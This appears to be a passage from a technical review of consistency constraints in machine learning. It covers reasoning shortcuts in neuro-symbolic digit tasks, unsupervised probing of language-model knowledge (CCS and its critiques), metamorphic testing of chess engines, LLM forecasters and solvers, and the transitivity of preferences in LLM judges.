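In the most accurate version, 92% of the gradient went to lowering antecedents. Almost all of that was in the right direction, but antecedents in this task are false so often that lowering them blindly would do about as well. The comparison with Gödel and Łukasiewicz is uneven, because both product versions gave the rules ten times as much weight. The two product versions rank in the opposite order to the one Medina Grespan and colleagues later found on digit sums, so the best implication evidently depends on the task. Van Krieken and colleagues got their largest gains by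 mixing operators from different logics, which meant losing some of the usual logical laws.

### Right sums from wrong digits

A network can also satisfy a rule non-vacuously on every example and still assign the wrong meanings to the symbols. Suppose it reads two handwritten digits, a fixed program adds them, and training checks only the sum. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that several pairs of digits give the same sum, so a correct total can come from misread images.

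Each further sum narrows the possibilities, but not always to one. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) writes one training set as a system of equations. It contains only four combinations of digits, and c₄, for example, is the value the network gives to images of a 4:

- c₀ + c₆ = 6
- c₄ + c₆ = 10
- c₂ + c₈ = 10
- c₄ + c₈ = 12

The four equations don't determine the five unknowns. If c₀ = t, then c₂ = 2 + t, c₄ = 4 + t, c₆ = 6 − t and c₈ = 8 − t. All five values must lie between 0 and 9, so t can be any whole number from 0 to 5. Six readings of the digits therefore fit the training set perfectly, but only the one with t = 0 is correct. With t = 1, the network reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 both as 5, and 8 as 7, and its four sums are still 6, 10, 10 and 12. More pictures of the same four combinations would not rule out the wrong readings. In the paper's experiments, some training methods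 very often settled on one of them. Takemura and Inoue describe a similar benchmark in which three readings satisfy all four rules.

Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) defines it as a predictor that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts behind them.

The error appears when the inputs or the rules change. Given a 2 and a 4, the network with t = 1 reads 3 and 5 and answers 8 instead of 6. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two alike, so a network that reports pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. Suppose the rule then changes so that, in an emergency, the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians on the road. When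 there is a pedestrian, the same network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

Test accuracy on the original task can't reveal this fault. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which are swaps of concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. In the first driving rule, "pedestrian" and "red light" can be swapped in this way.

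If several readings fit the data equally well, a network should ideally give each of them equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that networks with independent outputs instead pick one without evidence. Semantic loss had the same problem with the blurred photograph of a cat or a dog.

### Searching for truth with a consistency rule

The same ambiguity affects attempts to find out what a language model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth is unusual in that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the model's activations for something with this property. It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

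1. For each yes-or-no question, it writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. It records the model's activations for both texts.
3. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. It trains the probe to turn the activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true.

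The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. By itself it has a degenerate solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a loss of zero. The second term, the confidence term, adds 0.25 for those outputs and nothing for outputs of 1 and 0. It would also fail alone, because it is zero when both outputs are 0, but the first term adds 1 in that case.

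On ten datasets and five models of that time, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after being adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also withstood misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

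The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which uses the labels slightly. They also outlined a way to decide without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the ambiguity is much wider than that. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because the smaller of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has a loss of 0 even if the property is unrelated to the correct answer.

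The proof shows that such probes exist, but a probe of the kind CCS uses might be unable to represent them, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and 50 probes per experiment that differed only in their random starting values:

- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews that the probe should sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell the two words apart, with 100% accuracy.
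- **A stated opinion.** They added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review positive or negative, again at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion.
- **An implied opinion.** The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given.

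Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the second result, the probe may instead detect only whether the word after "Alice thinks" matches the word at the end of the text. Under either explanation, it isn't detecting the sentiment of the review.

They also found that CCS largely agrees with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, without using a consistency rule. In an earlier reanalysis, Emmons found that this method was 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from pairing "Yes" with "No" texts, and little from the consistency loss.

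Adding more logical rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", which don't obey the rules for "and" or "if". Farquhar and colleagues doubt this would be enough. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent what various people believe, and a person's false beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Later work has made the ambiguity easier to see and reduce. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step to the normalization to remove other prominent features before the search begins. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the search with a calculation that scores each direction in the activations by how consistent it is across the pairs. Several high scores are a sign that the data contain several candidates, though the scores don't identify which one corresponds to truth. Unsupervised elicitation, which Wen and colleagues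 introduced, also requires the labels to predict one another, which favours concepts the model already has.

### What removes the wrong solutions?

The five-digit example allows an exact comparison, because its six readings are easy to check against any further requirement.

| Added to the four sums | Readings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| A confidence term | 6 |
| The sum of 2 and 6 | 6 |
| Different digits must get different values | 2 |
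| The product of 4 and 6 | 2 |
| The product of 0 and 6 | 1 |
| The sum of 2 and 4 | 1 |
| The correct label for any one of the digits | 1 |

**Labelled anchors.** One labelled digit is enough here because the equations then determine the other four. Experiments also suggest that a few anchors can help a lot. The BERT model trained on the rules kept its accuracy with 1% of the labels, and Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a collapse by including the correct answer in 1% of their evaluation prompts. Anchors don't always work, however, and one of Dragonevskiy's ten anchored runs under the arbitrage penalty still clearly deteriorated.

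Substitutes that need no labels are weaker. One is to have the network redraw the images from the digits it predicts, which forces it to give different digits different values. In the example, this still allows a wrong reading with t = 5, where 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 become 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) likewise reports learned concepts that fit the rules and reproduce the input but are wrong. In one task from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), neither redrawing alone nor a term that favours varied predictions gave the right digits, but combining both with some labelled digits did.

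**Calibration terms.** A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. Requiring calibration doesn't exclude every degenerate solution. If half the statements are true, a network that answers 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalizes that answer, but it requires known outcomes, so it is another kind of labelled anchor. Yuan and colleagues used it this way for forecasts.

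A less demanding constraint fixes only the overall proportions of the answers. Burns and colleagues knew that half the answers in their datasets were "Yes", and adjusting the models' answers to match raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. This rules out giving the same answer to everything, but not the "Banana" probe, because the word appeared in exactly half the reviews. Confidence terms don't help choose between features either, since a network can assign full probability to any of the six readings of the digits, right or wrong.

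A second rule helps if it excludes wrong solutions that the first allows. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested this with three methods, including semantic loss. All three learned the wrong digits when trained on addition alone, but the right ones when trained on addition and multiplication together. Training data that cover more combinations of digits can have the same effect. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the addition task provably has no shortcuts when the data contain every pair of digits. Pairs of equal digits are enough to ensure this, because a pair of 4s, for example, requires 2c₄ = 8, so c₄ must be 4.

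The number of rules is a poor guide to whether they allow only the intended reading. The sum of 2 and 6 adds nothing to the example because (2 + t) + (6 − t) is 8 for every t. Similarly, a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies all the NLI rules, whichever answer it gives. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treats the question of whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading as a constraint problem that a program can examine before training.

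**Monitoring antecedents.** Vacuous satisfaction is the easiest of these failures to detect. The only number needed besides the two violation rates is the share of groups in which the antecedent holds. For the symmetry rule, this share fell from 26.8% to 5.3%. A large drop identifies the groups worth annotating, though it doesn't prove that the model is evading the rule. On labelled data, the share can be compared with the true share computed from the labels. Measuring how the gradient is divided between antecedents and consequents, as Van Krieken and colleagues did, can give a warning during training and needs no labels.

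This kind of monitoring misses reasoning shortcuts, because the digit network satisfies its rule on every training example. Detecting them usually requires labels for the concepts themselves, and Marconato and colleagues consider preventing them without extensive annotation an open problem.

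## How does metamorphic testing find faults that accuracy scores miss?

Consistency rules can also test a finished system without changing its weights. Software engineers developed this kind of testing for programs whose correct outputs nobody knows in advance.

### The oracle problem

An ordinary test compares a program's output with the right answer. The source of that answer, such as a person, a reference program or a table of known results, is called the test oracle. The oracle problem is that many programs have no oracle, or only one that is impractical to use often. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) consider this problem especially serious for machine learning, because people build these systems to answer questions that nobody has answered before.

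Accuracy uses labels as its oracle, so it covers only labelled inputs. It also scores each answer separately, so it can't reveal contradictions between answers.

Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, replaces the known answer with a metamorphic relation. This is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Suppose a programmer has written a new function to calculate sines and has no reference values. The sine function obeys the relation sin(π − x) = sin(x), so a test can go as follows:

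1. Choose a source case, such as x = 1.234.
2. Apply the transformation to get the follow-up case, π − 1.234 ≈ 1.9076.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Compare the outputs, which should be equal apart from rounding.

If the program returns 0.9438 for the source case and 0.9512 for the follow-up, at least one output is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

A pass proves much less than a failure. A program that mistakenly returned the square of the sine would pass both this test and a test of sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), because equal numbers have equal squares. It would fail sin(−x) = −sin(x), since squares are never negative, but a program that returned twice the sine would pass all three tests. A pass also covers only the inputs the tester tried.

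Metamorphic relations have the same form as the constraints used in training. For a language model, the source case might be a question and the follow-up case might be its negation.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such relations on tasks where people can't reliably judge single answers. One system was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Nobody can say exactly what the rating of a difficult position should be, but the rules of chess supply four relations:

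- **Board transformation.** If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it shouldn't change the rating.
- **Recommended move.** The rating should stay about the same after the engine's own choice of best move.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the rating.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving each player the other's position shouldn't change the rating for the player to move.

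The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

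Large differences were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. The engine almost always wins anyway, so its record of wins couldn't reveal such a fault.

Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions with the largest differences, found failures more often than random sampling did. With a stronger engine setting, it produced differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.05% for random positions.

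Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. For negation and paraphrase, a score above 0.2 means that the probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points. The monotonicity questions were about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A).

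| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The newer model did much better on the three simpler relations but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Models from 2026 vary widely, with arbitrage profits in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts differing by up to a hundredfold.

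The bail test used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record, all clearly better or worse than the original, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People often disagree about who should get bail, but an additional crime should not help a suspect.

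In another legal test, a BERT model classified cases by whether they involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision. But paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" decisions. Testing only random paraphrases can therefore miss a serious weakness.

### One question in five versions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested seven model configurations on 350 families of questions. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, and the model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A typical family looks like this:

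| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | If the lamp is on, the room is bright. The lamp is on. Is the room bright? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the room is not bright, the lamp is not on. The lamp is on. Is the room bright? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same premises as the base. Is it not the case that the room is not bright? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same premises as the base. Is the room not bright? | No |
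| Passive voice | Same premises as the base. Is the room made bright? | Yes |

Some families use De Morgan's laws or a rewording of "all" and "some" in place of one of these. The passive version is a surface control, which changes the wording but not the logic. If a model fails on the contrapositive but not on the passive, the change in wording alone probably isn't the cause.

A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout also fails. This test uses labels, but only one per family, because the transformations determine the other four. Each of the last three columns in the table shows how often the model answered both the base question and that column's reformulation correctly.

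| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
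| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 have the same base accuracy, but their family consistency differs by 26 points. If GPT-5.4-mini were wrong on a random 1.1% of all questions, it would get all five questions right in about 95% of families. Its actual score is 60.3%, which is too low to be explained by having five chances to fail instead of one, so it must have trouble with particular reformulations.

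For GPT-5.4-mini, the surface control supports the conclusion that logical changes cause the failures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it doesn't, because that model did slightly worse on the passive than on the contrapositive. The transformations also overlap more than their names suggest. In one family about nested negations, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed the opposite would be incorrect, which isn't contraposition.

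The effect of reasoning was uneven. The most consistent model was o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's unchanged, because a large gain offset a large loss. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The fall came from answering "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, when a different answer was expected each time. Prompting GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step made almost no difference.

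### Invalid transformations

A violation is evidence of a fault only if the relation is valid for that pair of inputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* notes that a relation that is too weak misses failures, while one that is too strong raises false alarms. Language models can now suggest relations, which saves work, but checking the suggestions is then the difficult part. In an early study that the survey cites, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine programs, and many were vague, unjustified or wrong. The survey recommends having experts review proposed relations and testing them against specifications and existing tests.

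Gu and Chen checked their questions by hand, but some of the failures may still be debatable. In everyday English, people answer negative questions differently: asked "Is the room not bright?", one person might say "No, it is bright" and another "Yes, it is". The questions about "all" and "some" may have a similar problem. If any of them require inferring "some A are B" from "all A are B", then "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, because in modern logic "all A are B" is true even when there are no A.

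If a trusted but slower method exists, a program can use it to check each pair. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) does this for neural networks that quickly approximate solutions to optimization problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city at the midpoint of a road on the best route should not change the length of the best route.

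This relation can fail because the solver rounds distances to whole numbers. A road of length 100.8 counts as 101, while its two halves of 50.4 count as 50 each, so the extra city makes the route one unit shorter. Nair and colleagues therefore solved both versions exactly and checked whether removing the extra city from a best route always gave a best route for the original map. With 100 cities, only 578 of 1,000 pairs passed these checks. The solver had found a provably best route every time, so correct answers to both versions weren't enough to show that the relation held.

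### Random variation between runs

A system that answers partly at random can give different answers to two equivalent inputs, even when the relation being tested is valid. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to each of two wordings of a question. The wording has no effect, but a tester who tries each wording once will get different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of trials.

The survey recommends running the same group of inputs repeatedly, comparing distributions instead of single outputs, and testing differences for statistical significance. If 50 runs of each wording give 40 and 39 "yes" answers, nothing suggests that the wording matters. If they give 40 and 25, it almost certainly does, because chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. At a 5% significance level, testing 1,000 pairs for which the relation holds would still produce about 50 false alarms.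 The survey also recommends recording the model version and settings, because providers can change a commercial model without notice.

Whether random disagreement counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. It makes the answer unreliable for a person who asks only once, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstands a wording. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT models the same question four times and estimated that randomness explained less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations.

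Sometimes a tester can control the randomness. Nair and colleagues tested DIFUSCO, a network that searches a graph for the largest group of points with no two linked. It starts from random numbers, one set for each point. Renumbering the points should not change the size of the group it finds. When the researchers only restarted the random number generator from the same value, the size changed in 36.4% of tests, because each point received different random numbers after the renumbering. When they kept each point's random numbers the same, all 250 tests passed.

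Rounding causes smaller differences of the same kind. To identify them, the researchers repeated tests of power-grid networks with more precise arithmetic. Differences due to rounding almost disappear with more digits, while real ones stay nearly the same. A test that required exact equality would have flagged all 53 combinations of model and relation, but 36 of them showed only rounding differences and 17 showed real ones.

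### Several correct answers

Two different outputs can both be correct. For example, two routes through the same cities may have the same length, so the test should compare lengths instead of the order of the cities.

If a test must compare the answers themselves, their difference can still give a minimum error. Suppose two predictions that should match differ by δ, while any two correct answers differ by at most D. If e₁ and e₂ are the distances from each prediction to its nearest correct answer, then

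δ ≤ e₁ + D + e₂

At least one prediction must therefore be wrong by (δ − D)/2 or more. If there is only one correct answer, D is zero and this minimum error is half the difference. If D is larger than δ, the test doesn't show that either prediction is wrong.

Nair and colleagues used metamorphic testing on GridSFM-Open, a network that predicts generator settings for a power grid. Renumbering the 14 connection points of a standard test grid changed one predicted setting by 0.30 units. A conventional solver's best solutions differed by at most 0.000024 on a grid of this size. If no other equally good solution exists, at least one of the two predictions was wrong by about 0.15 units.

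With these precautions, the tests still found faults that solution quality didn't reveal. On maps of 100 cities, a network called POMO found routes that were on average only 0.35% longer than the shortest, but rotating or mirroring the map changed the length of its route in 89.5% of tests. This violation rate measures only how often orientation affects the length, so the changes could be small.

The tests also helped locate faults. GridSFM-Open failed nearly the same relations with random weights as after training, so training wasn't needed to produce the failures. The researchers traced one failure to code that assigned signs using the connection points' arbitrary numbers. Correcting the code reduced the difference in the example from 0.30 to less than 0.000001.

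### From failed tests to training data

A metamorphic relation can also supply training data. Chen, Poon and colleagues tested this in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each follow-up image takes its label from the source image, so nobody has to annotate it. In one comparison, the first network trained on 1,500 labelled images and the second on 1,410 of them plus 90 slightly rotated copies of images already in the set, so the second needed 90 fewer human labels.

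The second network was more accurate, as it was in separate experiments with shifting, scaling, mirroring and distorting images. The mirroring relation applied only to 0, 1 and 8, since other digits don't keep their meaning when mirrored. All five differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, though the mirroring result would not pass a correction for five comparisons. The paper reports only significance levels, so the size of the gain is unknown. The settings also differed between relations, with altered copies making up between 3% and 25% of the training images.

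Chen and colleagues argue that the network learns the relation itself from the pairs. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the benefit of more varied images, because the network trained on each image separately, without information about which images formed a pair.

In a university course report, *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024) alternated testing and training. A program tests the network on a pool of relations, uses the failed ones to alter the training images, retrains the network and tests it again. Training also uses unlabelled images. If the network's prediction for a mildly altered image has high confidence, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label for a strongly altered version of the same image.

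The robustness score is the share of metamorphic tests that the network passes. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the correct class is among the network's five most probable classes. The table shows averages over four training algorithms.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with relations | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, with relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, few | 67.5% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
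| CIFAR-100, few | 12% | 11% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100, many labelled | 24.8% | 26.3% | 100% | 100% |

The report's summary gives an average robustness gain of 17 points, but these comparisons show a gain of at most 9 points, along with a 4-point loss in accuracy. The first two rows used only 0.1% of each dataset, or about 60 images, so even these differences are uncertain. When labels were plentiful, networks trained the ordinary way already passed every test.

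Robustness means little without accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one ordinary algorithm had 100% robustness but 6% accuracy, close to the 5% that guessing any five classes would give. This network may have come close to a degenerate solution, which Mostafa and colleagues warn such tests can't detect.

They also tried a relation that changes the label. They assumed that turning an image upside down changes a 6 into a 9 and a 2 into a 5. The first change is right, but an upside-down 2 still looks like a 2. Because they used this relation to create both the training and test labels, a network that learned the mistake would score higher.

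### Why some relations should be kept for testing

Training on a relation reduces violations of it by whatever means lowers the loss. The network might learn the principle behind the relation, but it might also learn to recognize one kind of rewording or to predict that the antecedent is false. All of these improve the score on that relation, so the score can no longer be used to tell them apart. Testing the relation on new inputs shows only whether the effect extends beyond the training examples.

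Testing a relation that was not used in training can provide independent evidence of consistency. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this with prompts instead of training, telling GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. A test of negation alone would have suggested a general improvement in consistency. Held-out relations can also improve, as transitivity did after Dragonevskiy's training on negation and question formats.

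Repairs to a program's design need the same check. After Nair and colleagues corrected GridSFM-Open's use of arbitrary numbers and row order, the model passed the tests for renumbering connection points and reordering tables but still failed ten of their 13 relations. They tested its accuracy and physical feasibility separately and could not show that the repair preserved both on every grid.

A held-out relation should not follow from the relations used in training. If a program satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), then it must also satisfy sin(3π − x) = sin(x), so testing that relation provides no new information. Testing sin(−x) = −sin(x) does, because a program that returns sin²(x) satisfies the first two relations but not this one. Researchers can look for such a program when they divide the relations into two sets, before training. They also need to avoid using held-out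 scores to choose between versions of a model, since that would gradually make the held-out set part of the training process.

Held-out relations still can't replace every label. The program that returns twice the sine passes all of these relations, but checking it against a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, reveals the error.

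## Does consistency training make decisions more stable?

Decision stability is the degree to which a model's decision stays the same when nothing relevant to it has changed. A model that rejects a loan application should still reject it if someone rewords the application, lists the two possible decisions in the opposite order or runs the model again. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes. A tester can compute separate flip rates for rewording, reordering and rerunning.

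When researchers trained language models to compare options more consistently, the models' decisions became more stable. For agents, the evidence in this section comes only from measurements, which can't show whether consistency training would help.

### Measures and the constraints behind them

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure stability over repeated runs by the average over tasks of

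(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. If d is the chance that two independent runs disagree, the score equals 1 − 2d. An agent that always fails scores 1, because the measure deliberately ignores whether the outcome is good.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. This measure can miss changes in the outcomes of individual tasks. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in each version, it scores 1, even though the outcome may have changed on as many as 40 tasks. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They did not train any models.

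Each kind of consistency constraint targets a particular instability:

| Constraint | Instability it targets |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The decision depends on the wording |
| Symmetry | The decision depends on which option comes first |
| Negation | The model picks the same option as both better and worse |
| Transitivity | The winner depends on which options the model compares first |
| Agreement among samples | Identical runs lead to different decisions |
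| End states | Two wordings of a task leave different bookings or records |

Flip-Flop Consistency and training on paired prompts reduced answer changes caused by reworded prompts and misleading cues. Neither method directly addresses cycles in a model's preferences.

### Why cycles make the winner depend on the order

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) uses this pattern to illustrate inconsistent preferences in language models that judge other models' answers. If a program compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on where it starts:

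| First comparison | Second comparison | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The option left out of the first comparison always wins. If the preferences were transitive, with A above B and B above C, A would win regardless of the order of the comparisons.

Cycles become harder to avoid as the number of options grows. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of preferences, and only two are cycles. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets, and only 120 of those rank the options without a cycle.

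### Measuring preferences

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured three properties of language models used as judges:

transitivity = (sampled groups of K items without a cycle) / (sampled groups)

commutativity = (pairs with the same preferred item in both orders) / (all pairs)

negation invariance = (ordered pairs where the negated question gets the opposite answer) / (all ordered pairs)

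The researchers mostly used groups of five items. For negation, they asked which of two summaries was better and then which was worse, keeping the summaries in the same order.

The three measures detect different faults. A judge that flipped a coin for every question would average about 12% on transitivity and 50% on the other two. A judge that always chose the first item would score 0% on commutativity and negation invariance, but 100% on transitivity, because the published algorithm for finding cycles compares each pair in only one order. High transitivity alone is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

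The study tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V2 and several Llama models. The models judged which summary was more coherent, which passage was more relevant to a search query and which event in a story came later. The table shows the range of scores when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Task | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
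|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 58–74% | 83–96% | 53–78% | 49–85% |
| Search passages | 58–66% | 68–95% | 56–87% | 39–89% |
| Story events | 60–74% | 86–97% | 56–92% | 50–91% |

On the summaries, Mistral-7B scored 95.1% for transitivity but only 59.9% for commutativity, so its preferences formed few cycles but often changed when the summaries swapped places.

Asking the models to reason step by step made their preferences less transitive. On the summaries, transitivity fell for all ten models, from an average of 90.8% to 64.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may apply slightly different standards each time they reason about a comparison. The researchers also found that models with more transitive preferences tended to give the same answer more often across ten repeats of a comparison. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that training for transitivity would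 make repeated answers more stable.

These scores come from old models, but newer judges are also inconsistent. In 2026, Liao and colleagues found that the six models they tested often gave verdicts on a set of rules that contradicted their verdicts on the individual rules.

### Repairing contradictory training data

Liu and colleagues' training method, REPAIR, removes contradictions from a set of recorded preferences before a model learns from them. It gives each item the score

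(wins − losses) / (comparisons)

and ranks the items by score. It then discards the original comparisons and derives a new set from the ranking.

Suppose annotators preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The first three preferences form a cycle. The scores are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. The new set has five comparisons and no cycle. It places A above B, C and D, and places B and C above D. This reverses the annotators' preference for C over A and drops their preference for B over C, because B and C have the same score. The method can also add negated versions, such as "D is worse than A". It needs no new annotations, but it can reverse a correct judgement.

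*ELSPR* removes the comparisons that cause cycles before an evaluator model trains on the rest, so it doesn't add any new ones.

The main experiment used about 14,800 human comparisons of summaries. Since these were already fairly consistent, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
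|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired and negated comparisons | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and commutativity came from simply training on the task, even when the labels contradicted each other. Repairing the data added about three points to each. Negation invariance improved only when the training data included negated questions, so removing one kind of instability did not remove the others. None of the repairs increased agreement with people.

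The repaired set was also about twice as large as the noisy one. In another experiment with sets of equal size, repair raised transitivity from 92.4% to 96.3% and commutativity from 79.6% to 88.9%, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. So the benefit doesn't depend on having more data. However, commutativity after training on noisy comparisons was 88.4% in one experiment and 79.6% in the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

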